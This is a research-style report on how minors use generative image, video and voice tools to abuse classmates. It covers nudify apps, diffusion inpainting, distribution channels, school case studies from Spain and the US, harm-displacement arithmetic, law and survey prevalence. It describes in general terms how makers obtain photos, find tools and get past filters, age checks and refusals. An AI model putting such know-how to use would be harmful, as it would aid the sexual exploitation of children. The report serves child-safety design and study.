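# Designing generative media products to prevent abuse between minors

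## How does abuse with generative media happen between minors, and where can a product intervene?

Generative media are images, video and audio that a machine-learning model produces from a user's instructions, often starting from a photo or recording of a real person. Some minors use them against other minors, mostly people they know from school. The best-documented form is the sexual deepfake, a fabricated or altered image or video that shows a real, recognisable person nude or in a sexual situation. Many are made with nudify apps, which are apps or websites that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The map for Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* links to 88 school-related incidents in 28 countries. It remains unclear how common the abuse is overall. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes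 the misuse of AI for intimate imagery as well documented, but systematic data on its prevalence and severity as limited.

An incident mainly involves two people. The maker uses the product to generate an image, video or audio, and the depicted child is the minor it shows or imitates. Most of the controls a company can build (account settings, age checks, warnings) act on its own users, but the depicted child has usually never used the product.

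Many companies' products play a part in making and spreading fake intimate images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies involved into 11 kinds. Training datasets, generative models and the user interfaces for those models make it possible to create the images. Distribution channels such as social platforms spread them. Search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and online communities of deepfake makers lead people to the tools. Developer platforms host models and code, service providers supply hosting and sign-in, and payment processors collect the money. The list doesn't include phones, although they are involved in almost every step when the abuse is between teenagers.

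### One incident, step by step

The incident below is a composite. The boy and the girl are invented, but surveys, interviews and news reports describe each of the steps.

A 15-year-old boy takes a screenshot of an ordinary photo that a girl in his year has posted, in which she is fully dressed. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), a Stanford policy brief that draws on 52 interviews, reports that people who make this material get such photos from social media accounts and school websites, or take the pictures themselves. The social platform could make minors' accounts private by default and hide their photos from people outside their contacts. This would give some protection against strangers, but a classmate is often an accepted contact already, and blocking screenshots would not stop him from photographing her in the corridor.

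The closest thing to direct evidence on how minors find tools for making sexual deepfakes is *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation. In it, 24 respondents said they had made sexual deepfakes of someone else. Of these, 71% had learned of the tool on social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a link somebody sent them; 70% had downloaded an app from their device's app store. The sample is so small that one respondent changes a figure by about four percentage points, and only around a third of the 24 had depicted a minor. But the pattern agrees with ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), which found that the trade in these tools extends well beyond fringe communities into search engines, app stores and social media.

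A platform can refuse the advertisement, a search engine can drop the result, an app store can reject the app, and a payment company can block the purchase. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* reports that in one Pennsylvania case, a boy spent 250 dollars on an app subscription. All of these companies can act before any image exists and without knowing anything about the girl. But a direct link from a friend bypasses most of these controls.

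The boy uploads the photo and within minutes has a realistic fake nude with the girl's face. The software has painted over part of the picture, not uncovered anything beneath it.

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains for non-specialists. A diffusion model learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures how shapes, colours and textures relate to words. To produce a new picture, it starts from random visual noise and removes the noise in steps, bringing the result closer to the instruction each time. Inpainting applies this process to only one part of an existing photo, in this case the clothed body. The face, hair and background can stay as the camera recorded them, and the model matches the new content to the surrounding skin tone, light and posture.

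Everyone at school recognises the girl because much of the picture is still a real photo of her. The model generates the body from patterns in its training pictures. Ding and colleagues note that an undressing app from 2019 could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. Face-swapping tools instead keep somebody else's body and replace the face.

The generator is the product with the most points at which to stop the act:

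- Its developer can keep sexual material out of the training data. Removing only abusive images of children is not enough, since a model that has learned both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual material may be able to combine them.
- It can refuse the instruction, or examine the finished picture and withhold it.
- It can run depicted-minor detection, software that judges whether the person in a photo or output looks under 18, whoever the user is.
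- It can apply a likeness lock, a control that stops a product from generating a person's face, body or voice unless that person has agreed.
- It can use age assurance, meaning any method of establishing the user's own age or age band, from a typed birthday to an identity document.

All of these assume a company that wants to stop the act and still controls the model. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that once somebody has downloaded an open model, no central authority can restrict its use, and users can switch off its built-in filters. Nudify apps are built to do what the filters are meant to prevent. Most nudify sites have terms that forbid sexual images of children, according to the UK charity Internet Matters (2024). Such terms do little unless software checks the photos, and Pfefferkorn found that the apps do not consistently bar photos of minors, either in their terms or in practice.

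**The first share.** The boy posts the picture in a group chat with six friends. Of the 24 makers in Thorn's survey, 30% had shared an image with people at their school, 26% with the person it depicted and only 7% with strangers, for instance on a website. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,314 US teenagers, 341 had shared AI-generated sexual content or knew somebody who had. Of these, 55% said it was shared through disappearing stories, 48% through private group chats and 45% through one-to-one messages. Their answers also cover fake images of celebrities and fictional characters, so they are only a rough guide to how pictures of classmates are shared. Still, both surveys suggest that images tend to go to small, semi-private audiences, where a platform's moderators see least.

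The messaging app and the phone are the products involved here, and either could detect nudity in an outgoing picture and add friction, meaning a warning, delay or extra step that slows sending without forbidding it. If the chats are encrypted so that the messaging company cannot read them, the check has to run on the phone. Hash matching, a more established technique, compares a short numerical fingerprint of a file with a list of fingerprints of known abusive files, so that companies can find copies without sharing the original. It cannot catch this first message because the picture is only a few minutes old and its fingerprint isn't on any list.

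Two of the six friends send the picture on, and by the next morning it has reached another school. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe how such images spread beyond the original group through sharing, leaks and online circulation, victimising the child again each time. Forwarding the picture took each friend one tap, without finding a tool or uploading a photo, so a warning or a limit on forwarding might work on them even if it would not have worked on the boy. Hash matching becomes useful once someone has reported the first copy.

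On the third day, a friend shows the girl the picture. No product has alerted her, and without that friend she might not have learned of it for weeks. Some depicted children never find out. In Thorn's survey, 27% of those who had made such images said they had shared them with nobody. A product could in theory search for a child's face and alert her, but it would first have to collect her facial data.

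She does not tell her parents right away. The adviser Laura Tierney told Education Week (2025) that many children fear their parents will overreact or take their phones away. In Thorn's survey, 62% of respondents who had never been depicted, as far as they knew, expected to tell a parent or trusted relative if it happened, while 34% of the 82 who had been depicted did so.

The girl blocks the boy, and her sister reports the picture to the platform. Blocking was the most common response in Thorn's group of 82, at 48%, while 35% reported the person to a platform. Blocking hides the boy from the girl, but other people can still see the picture. Reporting can do more, because in the United States the Take It Down Act requires covered platforms to remove a qualifying image within 48 hours of a valid request. The platform can also share the image's digital fingerprint with other platforms.

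A company can also start the process itself. In October 2026, a teenager was arrested in Texas after TikTok gave information to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, according to CBS News' *North Texas teen accused of possessing, uploading AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). In what appears to be the same case, the accused was 16 and faced three felony allegations, according to WBAP's *Parker County Teen Accused Of Using AI To Create Nude Images* (2026).

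### Abuse without nudity

Some incidents don't involve fake nudes. A maker can put a classmate in a humiliating video, fake a confession with a cloned voice, or use generated pictures to run an account in another child's name. Both the maker and the victim can also be adults. 404 Media's *Schools are failing to protect students from non-consensual deepfakes* mentions a Maryland school employee whom police arrested over AI-generated audio that imitated the principal.

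Non-sexual abuse follows much the same steps, but products have less to go on when detecting it. A sexual deepfake of a minor is identifiable from the image alone, so software can look for nudity and a young face without knowing who the people are or what they think of each other. A generated clip of a boy slipping in the canteen might be a joke he helped make, or the fourth such clip of him that week. The harm from a fake recorded confession depends on what the voice says and who believes it. No classifier can judge these harms from the file alone, so the more useful controls are a likeness lock on faces and voices, a quick route for reporting impersonation, and labels that mark a recording as generated.

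Blocking non-sexual media also carries a risk of over-blocking that hardly arises with fake nudes. Teenagers often make silly videos of one another, and the parenting advice in Education Week assumes that a child will know a classmate who has made one, perhaps an innocuous one. The Thorn and Common Sense Media figures above cover only sexual imagery, so they don't show how often other kinds of media turn into bullying.

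### The legal position

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, and in many countries the term covers AI-generated imagery. US federal law prohibits producing, distributing and possessing it, including realistic computer-generated images, as the FBI reminded the public in March 2024. Pfefferkorn explains that federal law banned altered photos of real children, known as "morphed" images, long before nudify apps existed, and dozens of states have since passed their own laws, partly to close gaps. Long-standing UK child protection law also treats these images as CSAM, according to Internet Matters. NCMEC's *Briefly* notes that AI-generated CSAM is already illegal in many jurisdictions, even where lawmakers did not have it in mind.

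Minors can be charged for making abusive AI-generated images of other minors. Two boys in Canada face charges over AI-generated images of girls at their school, according to The Canadian Press' *Boys charged after exploitative images of girls at Edmonton school* (2026), and PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools* mentions prosecutions of students in Florida and Pennsylvania. Such charges appeared to be rare in the United States when Pfefferkorn wrote in mid-2025. Legislators had written most of the new state laws without considering that the offender might be a child, as some of the legislators and staff involved admitted in interviews. A few states require counselling or an educational programme for young or first-time offenders. Pfefferkorn favours that approach over criminal penalties, though some interviewees wanted prosecution.

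The law also targets people much more than products. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found five that explicitly target technology companies. Abuse without nudity falls outside CSAM law and comes under rules on harassment, bullying or impersonation, where they exist. Some newer statutes are broader. PBS reports that at least half the US states passed legislation in 2025 on realistic fabricated images and sounds.

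In Thorn's survey, 78% of 13- to 17-year-olds said it was illegal for a minor to make a sexual deepfake of another minor, so a notice that only states the law would tell most teenagers little new.

### Reducing harm and moving it

If the generator in the composite incident had refused the boy's photo, he might have given up. He might also have opened a second app, and then the refusal would have changed very little for the girl. Displacement occurs when a person carries out a blocked act with another tool or through another channel.

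Abuse that one product blocks can move to another tool. Ding and colleagues report that in 2025 one model-sharing site banned models built on the likeness of real people, and users moved more than 5,000 of them to a different host. They also describe how X put Grok's image feature behind a paywall in one place while free users could still use the same model in others. Abuse can also move to a more private channel. If a platform scans public posts, users may share the picture in a group chat instead, where fewer people see it but nobody outside the group can report it.

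A simple account keeps track of this:

remaining harm = attempts not blocked + (blocked attempts completed elsewhere × relative harm of those)

Relative harm is the harm of a displaced act divided by the harm of the original act. It is above 1 if the second tool produces more explicit material, or if the new channel makes the picture harder to find and remove. It is below 1 if the second picture is more crudely made or reaches fewer people.

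Suppose a safeguard blocks 80 of 100 attempts, and the makers complete 40 of the blocked attempts elsewhere, each with 1.5 times the harm. The remaining harm is 20 + (40 × 1.5) = 80, down from 100. Harm has fallen by only 20%, although the company can truthfully say that it blocks 80% of attempts. The table varies these assumptions. All the figures here and in the table are invented.

| Attempts blocked, of 100 | Completed elsewhere | Relative harm | Remaining harm | Change |
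|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | – | 20 | −80% |
| 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 40 | −60% |
| 80 | 40 | 1.5 | 80 | −20% |
| 80 | 60 | 1.5 | 110 | +10% |

A safeguard reduces total harm only if the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere, multiplied by their relative harm, is below 1. In the example, that product is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If the product is above 1, blocking more attempts increases total harm because it pushes more people towards the more harmful route.

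Most of these quantities have not been measured. A company's logs show how many requests it refused but not what users did next in other companies' apps, and one persistent boy who tries five times may appear as five blocked attempts. Ding and colleagues list the knock-on effects of interventions among the questions that still need research, and most of the displaced users in their examples were not schoolchildren. Young makers told Thorn that their motives included curiosity, a dare, arousal and revenge on a bully. A girl acting on a dare might plausibly stop at the first refusal, while a boy bent on revenge might not. If so, displacement would be lower among minors than among committed adult users, but nobody appears to have measured it.

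The formula also leaves out the burden that falls on the possible target. A burden shift is a safeguard that leaves that person to do the work of prevention or bear its downsides. Examples include telling girls to make their accounts private and a removal system that starts only when the depicted child files a report. Fowler, in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, a July 2026 article for Common Sense Media, writes that the cleanup falls to "the kid in the image".

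Some teenagers already limit what they share online because they fear sexual deepfakes. In the survey by Common Sense Media, 67% were at least somewhat worried about appearing in one, girls more often than boys. Among those who were worried, 30% had made their accounts private, 23% posted pictures of themselves less often, 14% had stopped posting them and 9% had deleted accounts. Schools in Australia and South Korea have let students remove their photos from the yearbook.

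Measures like these may well prevent some images, and the formula would then show fewer attempts and less harm. But it doesn't count the loss to a girl who is missing from her own yearbook, so that loss needs a separate entry next to the formula's result.

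## What do the recorded school incidents show?

In April 2026, the technology magazine WIRED and Indicator, which has long covered nudify apps, published the fullest public list of school incidents, a map of cases at nearly 90 schools since 2023. Each entry links to published coverage. Indicator restricted the map to schools to make the cases easier to compare, so the map leaves out university students, teachers and minors targeted elsewhere.

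The total of more than 640 children is a minimum, because many of the articles don't give the number of pupils shown in the images and the map doesn't include incidents that no outlet covered. Survey-based estimates are much higher. UNICEF's is 1.2 million children in 11 countries.

### Five cases

**Almendralejo, Spain.** In August or September 2023, boys in this south-western town made fake nudes of 20 girls aged 11 to 15. *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025) reports the juvenile court's findings. The boys took photos from the girls' social media profiles and altered them with at least two apps, which they had reached through links on Telegram. They shared the pictures in two WhatsApp groups.

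The girls' parents went to the police. One mother said many of the girls had kept quiet for fear of being blamed, according to Scottish Legal News' *Spain*. In June 2024, about nine months after the images spread, the court gave 15 boys a year of supervised release with lessons on sex, equality and the use of technology. The boys were 13 to 15 years old, Futurism reports. The court returned their phones after a factory reset, which could not remove copies from other people's phones. The judgment doesn't mention compensation for the girls. Two years after the incident, Spain's data protection agency fined one boy 2,000 euros for spreading the images, and his family paid a reduced 1,200, according to Ara's *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025).

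A private account did not protect a 15-year-old at Westfield High School in New Jersey. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes a lawsuit by the girl and her family. According to the lawsuit, a boy at her school asked to follow her on Instagram in the summer of 2023, and she accepted. He then allegedly copied photos of her and several other girls, made sexual images with an AI app and shared them in a Snapchat group.

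Some of the girls depicted alerted the school in October. One of them told Singer that administrators quietly took boys aside for questioning but called the girls to the office over the intercom. In an email to parents, the principal called the incident very serious but also referred to "widespread misinformation" and said the school believed any images had been deleted. The district provided group counselling. One girl's mother said administrators told her they had suspended the boy for one or two days.

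**Issaquah, Washington.** A 14-year-old boy at Issaquah High School found a nudify website through TikTok and opened it in a web browser, according to the police report used in 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report?* He used photos from Instagram and school events to make nude images of at least six girls aged 14 and 15, and allegedly of a staff member. Pupils saw the images on Snapchat and at the lunch table. Witnesses said he had also shown friends how to make them.

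The school learned of the rumours on 18 October 2023 and kept its inquiry internal, led by a staff member who was depicted in the images. Valley Record's *Schools navigate the new world of explicit AI-generated images* (2024) describes what followed. A parent who had heard little from the school went to the police on 20 October. When a detective asked the assistant principal why the school had not reported the images, she asked what she was supposed to report. The school notified child protection services on 24 October, six days after staff first heard of the images. The district maintained that the law didn't require it to report fake images to the police. It temporarily expelled the boy, who has since returned. The district says it offered support to the affected students.

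At Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, the most visible punishment went to a girl depicted in nude images that were going round. *13-year-old girl attacked a boy* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025) gives an hour-by-hour account of the case. At about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, the girl and two friends told the guidance counsellor about the images, which they had heard about from boys but had not seen. The images were on Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after someone views them, and the sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media but didn't find them. At 2 p.m. the principal still had no pictures and doubted that any existed.

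Fifteen minutes later, the girl boarded the school bus and saw a boy showing the images to a friend. She hit him, and other pupils joined in. The district expelled her, and she spent more than ten weeks out of the school. Her father said she began skipping meals, and he arranged therapy for her depression and anxiety. The school board let her return on 7 November on probation, which barred her from sports and dances until late January.

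The sheriff's department did not charge her. It charged one boy three weeks after the fight and a second in December, each with ten counts of spreading AI-generated images. Investigators eventually found images of eight pupils and two adults. The district, citing privacy law, will not discuss the boys' school discipline. Hollingsworth and Brook do not say where the photos came from or which tool generated the images.

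**Radnor, Pennsylvania.** On 2 December 2025, boys told five first-year girls at Radnor High School that a classmate had made sexual videos of them. In a Snapchat conversation that night, one boy urged the others not to tell the girls' parents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026). The parents emailed the school the next morning. O'Halloran (2026) reports in *Mom, they think I'm lying* that an anonymous tip line also received two calls.

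The district later said the boy had used publicly available photos and an app that animates pictures. According to 404 Media, he had paid for a subscription to the app through Apple's App Store. His parents had already taken his phone away, but he told friends he had confessed only to the spending, not to what the app was for.

Parents said police told them the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis. The girls had heard that the videos were more explicit. The app and the videos were no longer on his phone, and police told the parents they had not subpoenaed the app's operator or any social media company. On 16 January 2026, the district told families that the app had made pupils "appear to move and dance" and that investigators had seen nothing inappropriate. A week later, police announced that they had charged a juvenile with harassment over possible sexualised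 imagery.

The assistant principal, a man, interviewed girls alone. One rang her mother in tears because she thought the school believed she was lying. The school offered counselling and, according to parents, told the girls they could use quiet rooms or leave lessons early to avoid the boys. Juvenile proceedings in Pennsylvania are normally closed, so the outcome for the boy is not public.

The people who made the pictures reached their tools through Telegram links, a video platform and web browser, and an app store, so no single company could have blocked all of these routes. In every case where the sharing channel is known, people sent the pictures in private messages or showed them to others on their phones.

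### Cases without nudity

Well-documented incidents of non-sexual abuse between pupils are hard to find. The Radnor case would seem to be one from the district's January message alone, because animating a photo so that a classmate appears to dance is humiliating but not necessarily sexual. That message was incomplete, however, and the same app could evidently produce both sexual and non-sexual videos. An app reviewer who tested it on a harmless photo might have seen nothing wrong.

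To Vima, carrying a Wall Street Journal article, reports that a 16-year-old boy in Canada used a ten-second voice message from a girl he liked to create a Character.AI chatbot that speaks in her voice. He discussed sexual fantasies with it, but a nudity filter would not catch this because there is no image. Character.AI says his behaviour breaks its rules and that it removes impersonations when somebody reports them, but the girl cannot report the bot because she does not know it exists.

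The public record is clearer on impersonation of teachers. Middle-school pupils in the Great Valley district of Pennsylvania created 22 fake TikTok accounts in their teachers' names, some with sexual depictions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Accounts like these don't require generative media, so much of this abuse would continue even with controls on image generators.

### How schools and police responded

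Two more Pennsylvania cases help show what early reporting can and cannot achieve. In March 2025, boys in the Council Rock district told their principal about images of girls at a middle school. Lancaster Country Day School received an anonymous tip in November 2023, and parents told the police in May 2024.

| School or district | Delay before police knew | Who told them |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth Ward | Same day | The girls |
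| Radnor | Same day, according to the district | The school |
| Westfield | Little or none, according to the district | The school |
| Issaquah | 2 days | A parent |
| Council Rock | 5 days, according to parents | The school |
| Lancaster | About 6 months | Parents |

The Lancaster delay may have allowed further harm. *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) reports that the boys, who were 14 at the time, made about 350 images of at least 59 girls. In a lawsuit, 13 of the girls and their parents allege that the image-making continued until at least May 2024, half a year after the tip (Bot Mutiny, *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students*, 2026). The prosecutor said the law had not required the school to report the tip to the state's child abuse hotline.

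In Louisiana and Radnor, police knew within a day, but investigators had no picture and girls still felt that the adults didn't believe them. In Council Rock, police obtained images by sending Snapchat a subpoena. According to parents, the material identified 11 victims and led police to a second boy. Police may therefore still be able to get an image from the company, at least for a while, after it has disappeared from the children's phones. Messaging apps could plausibly help by preserving the evidence as soon as a recipient reports a message, before anyone has to persuade a sceptical principal. The person reporting need not be the child in the image, since boys raised the alarm in Council Rock.

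The consequences for makers varied widely. Singer reports that the Beverly Hills district approved the expulsion of five pupils within two weeks of a similar incident, although privacy rules kept it from confirming that they were the makers. The Lancaster boys admitted what they had done and received probation, 60 hours of community service and an order to pay restitution. In Hingham, Massachusetts, a boy who had admitted making an image faced no formal discipline. The district investigated for nearly five months and found too little evidence that the behaviour had occurred in its schools, although To Vima reports that pupils had taken screenshots of the picture and passed them round the hallways. These cases are too few and too different to show which response deters other pupils.

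The practical burdens often fell on the depicted children. In Iowa, a group of boys used a paid website to target about 50 pupils, and one of the girls they targeted now takes her classes online. One Lancaster girl told the court that all her friends had changed schools. Detectives there had asked girls to identify their own faces in the pornographic pictures. In Council Rock, the boys changed schools instead, but only after formal demand letters, according to a lawyer for four of the parents.

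Schools have had several years of such cases to learn from, but many educators still know little about the risk, according to a November 2026 EdWeek Research Center survey reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026).

### The study of 1,331 incidents

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across a much broader range of AI harms to children. They gathered 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI was materially involved and a minor was harmed or plausibly at risk. They took 1,143 from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 141 from a repository called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The collection includes school deepfakes as well as incidents involving chatbots, toys, recommendation algorithms and a weapons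 detector that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

Jiao and colleagues gave each incident one code for the harm to individuals, one for the wider harm to society and one for the "primary failure mode", meaning the most immediate thing that went wrong. Two team members coded independently and then settled their disagreements. Their agreement before discussion was measured on a random sample of 150 incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Firm conclusions conventionally require more than 0.80, so the researchers call their findings on failure modes provisional. Agreement on whether to flag a case as a plausible worst case was only 0.58 on a related statistic, Cohen's kappa.

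The coders attributed 779 incidents (59%) to failures in how organisations deployed or governed a system, or in how the system fitted its setting. They attributed 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model's own behaviour and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for a third of all incidents (447). The most common failure among these was a violation of contextual norms, such as expectations about age and consent (138 incidents), followed by malicious use (100).

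These numbers support the view that a model can pass its safety tests and still harm children once a company puts it into the wrong product. They don't show that safeguards inside the model matter less. A nudify app that undresses a 13-year-old in a photo is working as its developer intended, so a coder who can choose only one type of failure will naturally record misuse or a broken norm, even if a refusal by the model would have prevented the picture. The coders also disagreed most about how to classify the type of failure. Jiao and colleagues describe their results as associations and make no claim about causes.

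Their categories also can't isolate abuse between minors, because the team did not code who made an image or whether the harmed child had used the product. The team removed duplicates, but some events may still appear more than once because, as it acknowledges, repositories may log related events separately. For example, the OECD monitor has a November 2025 entry for the data protection fine over the 2023 Almendralejo images, *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025).

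### Can a control on the user protect a child who never used the product?

Jiao and colleagues use Almendralejo as a worked example. They write that the depicted girls never used the app, so "controls conditioned on the user cannot reach this case". They recommend checking that the person shown has consented and restricting what the generator will produce.

The argument holds for any safeguard attached to the depicted child's account, since she doesn't have one, but it doesn't hold for every user. All 15 boys in Almendralejo were under 16. If both apps had reliably established their ages and refused to serve minors, none of the boys could have made the pictures from his own account. The researchers' first recommendation is similar. They say photorealistic editing of real people should be off by default for minors, with age assurance stronger than a typed birthday.

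Whether that would have helped depends on the tool. The operator of an undressing service that spreads through Telegram links has little reason to turn away customers, and the boys could have moved to another link. At Radnor, the boy who made the content paid for an app through a mainstream store. A store with his age on record could have withheld the app, but only if somebody had recognised that an app for animating photos was unsuitable for a 14-year-old. A weak age check can also fail. The Canadian boy gave his age as 18 when he joined Character.AI and kept his access after the company stopped teenagers from having open-ended conversations with its bots.

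An age check also does not stop an 18-year-old pupil from making the same picture, or an older friend from making it for somebody else. A likeness lock or depicted-minor detection would apply to users of any age. But in abuse between minors the maker is by definition a minor, so age assurance might help, as it cannot when the maker is an adult.

### What press records cannot show

A case reaches the press when somebody discovers the images, tells an adult and then talks to a reporter, goes to court or causes enough trouble for a school that others notice. Some cases drop out at each step. Singer notes that the small, affluent communities of Westfield and Beverly Hills were among the first to acknowledge incidents publicly. That may reflect which parents have the time and money to press a complaint more than where the abuse happens. Jiao and colleagues used mostly English-language sources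 and did not code countries, so their collection cannot correct for this.

A rising number of reports is equally hard to interpret, because it could reflect more abuse, more awareness or more interest from editors. According to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* (2025), such incidents did not yet seem to have overwhelmed schools.

Even heavily covered cases can lack the details a product designer most needs. Bot Mutiny reports that the families suing over the Lancaster images named the image-generation companies as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10" because they don't know which firms made the tools. At Radnor the tool is known, but no investigator has seen the videos. Children's own accounts are also rare. Jiao and colleagues point out that every incident in their collection comes through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, not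 directly from the child.

Press records also contain almost no failed attempts. If a boy uploads a photo, the generator refuses it and he gives up, nobody files a complaint and no article appears. If he then succeeds with another tool, the coverage may mention only the second one. A list of incidents can therefore show how the people who made the images got past or avoided safeguards, but not how often a safeguard stopped somebody.

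## How many minors make these images or are shown in them?

Estimates of how many young people have made AI-generated sexual images range from 2% (Thorn) to 55% (Steel, 2026, *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*). The broadest source on children shown in the images is UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), which draws on household surveys by UNICEF and its partners. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, asked high-school students what they had heard about at school, and Common Sense Media quotes its result.

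| Survey | Who answered | When | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Sept–Oct 2024 | Made a sexual deepfake of somebody else | 2% |
| | | | Somebody made one of them | 6% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | January 2025 | Used a nudify app on a picture of themselves | 55% |
| | | | Victim of an image made without consent | 36% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | Nov–Dec 2025 | Made AI sexual content of anyone, real or fictional | 8% |
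| CDT | US high-school students | Published October 2025 | Heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school | 12% |
| UNICEF Innocenti | About 9,000 internet users aged 12–17 in nine countries | 2024–2025 | Somebody made an AI sexual image of them in the past year | 2% on average |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how the survey questions are worded. Thorn's 2% covers only people who made images of someone else, and most of those images showed adults. Of the 24 people who made them, 36% had depicted a minor. That is about nine of the 1,200 people surveyed, or less than 1%.

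Common Sense Media's 8% is based on a much broader definition, which includes fictional characters, celebrities, the teenagers themselves and pictures of people in revealing clothing. Of the 231 respondents who had made such content or knew somebody who had, 51% said it showed fictional characters and 36% said it showed friends or peers. If the same 36% applied to the makers alone, about 3% of US teenagers would have made AI sexual content of a friend or peer. This estimate is rough because many of the 231 were describing what somebody else had made.

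CDT's 12% measures how many people have heard about such images, which can be far more than the number who make them or are shown in them. If one boy in a school of 1,000 pupils makes pictures of ten girls and everybody hears about it, 0.1% of pupils are makers, 1% are depicted and 100% would say yes to CDT's question. The same applies, less strongly, to questions about acquaintances. In Thorn's survey, 12% personally knew somebody who had made or passed on sexual deepfakes of others while under 18, six times the share who admitted making one.

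### Can 55% be right?

In Steel's paper, 55.3% of the teenage participants had used a nudify app to create at least one image of themselves. The detail that the images were of themselves is in the results but not in the summary, so someone who reads only the summary could easily think they were of classmates.

Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with other research on sexual images. Steel cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which 14.8% of adolescents had created sexual images of themselves. In Thorn's survey, 13% of teenagers had shared sexual imagery of themselves. In Steel's survey, 44% had shared a nudified picture of themselves, more than three times the share in Thorn's.

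Careless answering could inflate the result. Steel offered five answers, from never having done something to doing it on a regular basis, and the 55% includes everyone who chose one of the four answers above "never". A teenager who clicks at random therefore lands in the "yes" group 80% of the time. Suppose the true share is 8%, borrowing Common Sense Media's figure, and call the share of random clickers r:

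0.8r + 0.08(1 − r) = 0.553

This gives r = 0.66, so about two thirds of respondents would have to be clicking at random. That would be surprising, because the survey company had already removed people who answered too fast or in obvious patterns.

Another result from the same survey makes it even less likely that careless answering alone explains the total. Only 33% said they had shared naked AI images of adults. Random clickers would say yes to that question 80% of the time too, so they can make up at most 0.33 ÷ 0.8 = 41% of the sample. Even with that many, about 38% of the careful respondents must have said they had nudified themselves. Steel also reports that most use was exploratory, not habitual, whereas random clicks would spread evenly across the scale. Careless answering may still have added to the total.

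The way families entered the survey is probably a bigger problem. Steel's consent form, with a copy of the questions, went to 9,098 parents, and 967 (11%) agreed. Steel acknowledges that the other parents' children may differ. At the extreme, if 55% of the consenting parents' children had made an image and none of the other children had, the share across all the families would be about 6%. That extreme is implausible, since most people ignore survey invitations whatever the subject, but it shows how little a sample like this can establish about all the families.

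The survey has other oddities. Of the 936 young people who agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside the survey's 13-to-17 range. A fifth of the final sample answered with a parent present, and their answers did not differ significantly from the rest, which is surprising for questions about sexual images. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question and counted an ordinary photo filter or a virtual clothes-fitting app.

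I would not use the 55% figure to estimate how many teenagers make fake nudes, and it doesn't measure how many make them of classmates.

The smaller figures have weaknesses too. Common Sense Media recruited from panels of people who sign up to take surveys, and its margin of error of 2.7 percentage points doesn't account for how these families may differ from others. A rare behaviour is also easy to overcount. Thorn counted 24 makers among its 1,200 respondents. If 24 respondents had picked yes or no at random, about 12 of them would have said yes, which is half the number of makers Thorn counted. Some real makers will also have kept quiet about something they know to be illegal, which lowers the count. When Thorn asked minors in 2023 whether friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, 11% said yes and another 10% preferred not to say.

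### How many children do the images show?

Three of the surveys roughly agree on the share of respondents shown in these images. Thorn's figure is 6%, both for all respondents and for those aged 13 to 17. In Common Sense Media's survey, 11% of the 586 teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content had seen some of themselves, or about 5% of the whole sample. Some of these teenagers may have made the content themselves. UNICEF Innocenti's average is lower, at 2%, but covers a single year.

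In a school of 1,000 pupils, 2% to 6% would mean 20 to 60 children shown in these images. Fewer pupils would have made an image of another pupil, perhaps 10 to 30 if the true share lies between Thorn's figure and the 3% estimated above. This gap is plausible because one maker can target many people, as in the Lancaster case.

UNICEF has published two totals. *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (February 2026) gives a total of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries. The later report by UNICEF Innocenti gives 1.1 million in nine countries: Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children in each country, then multiplied the share who said yes by the estimated number of children online.

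This method is stronger than an opt-in panel, but the totals are still based on few answers. Brazil accounts for about 500,000 of the 1.1 million, an estimate based on roughly 30 children, or 3% of its sample. National rates ranged from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia, and with samples of this size, differences of about one percentage point between countries could easily be due to chance.

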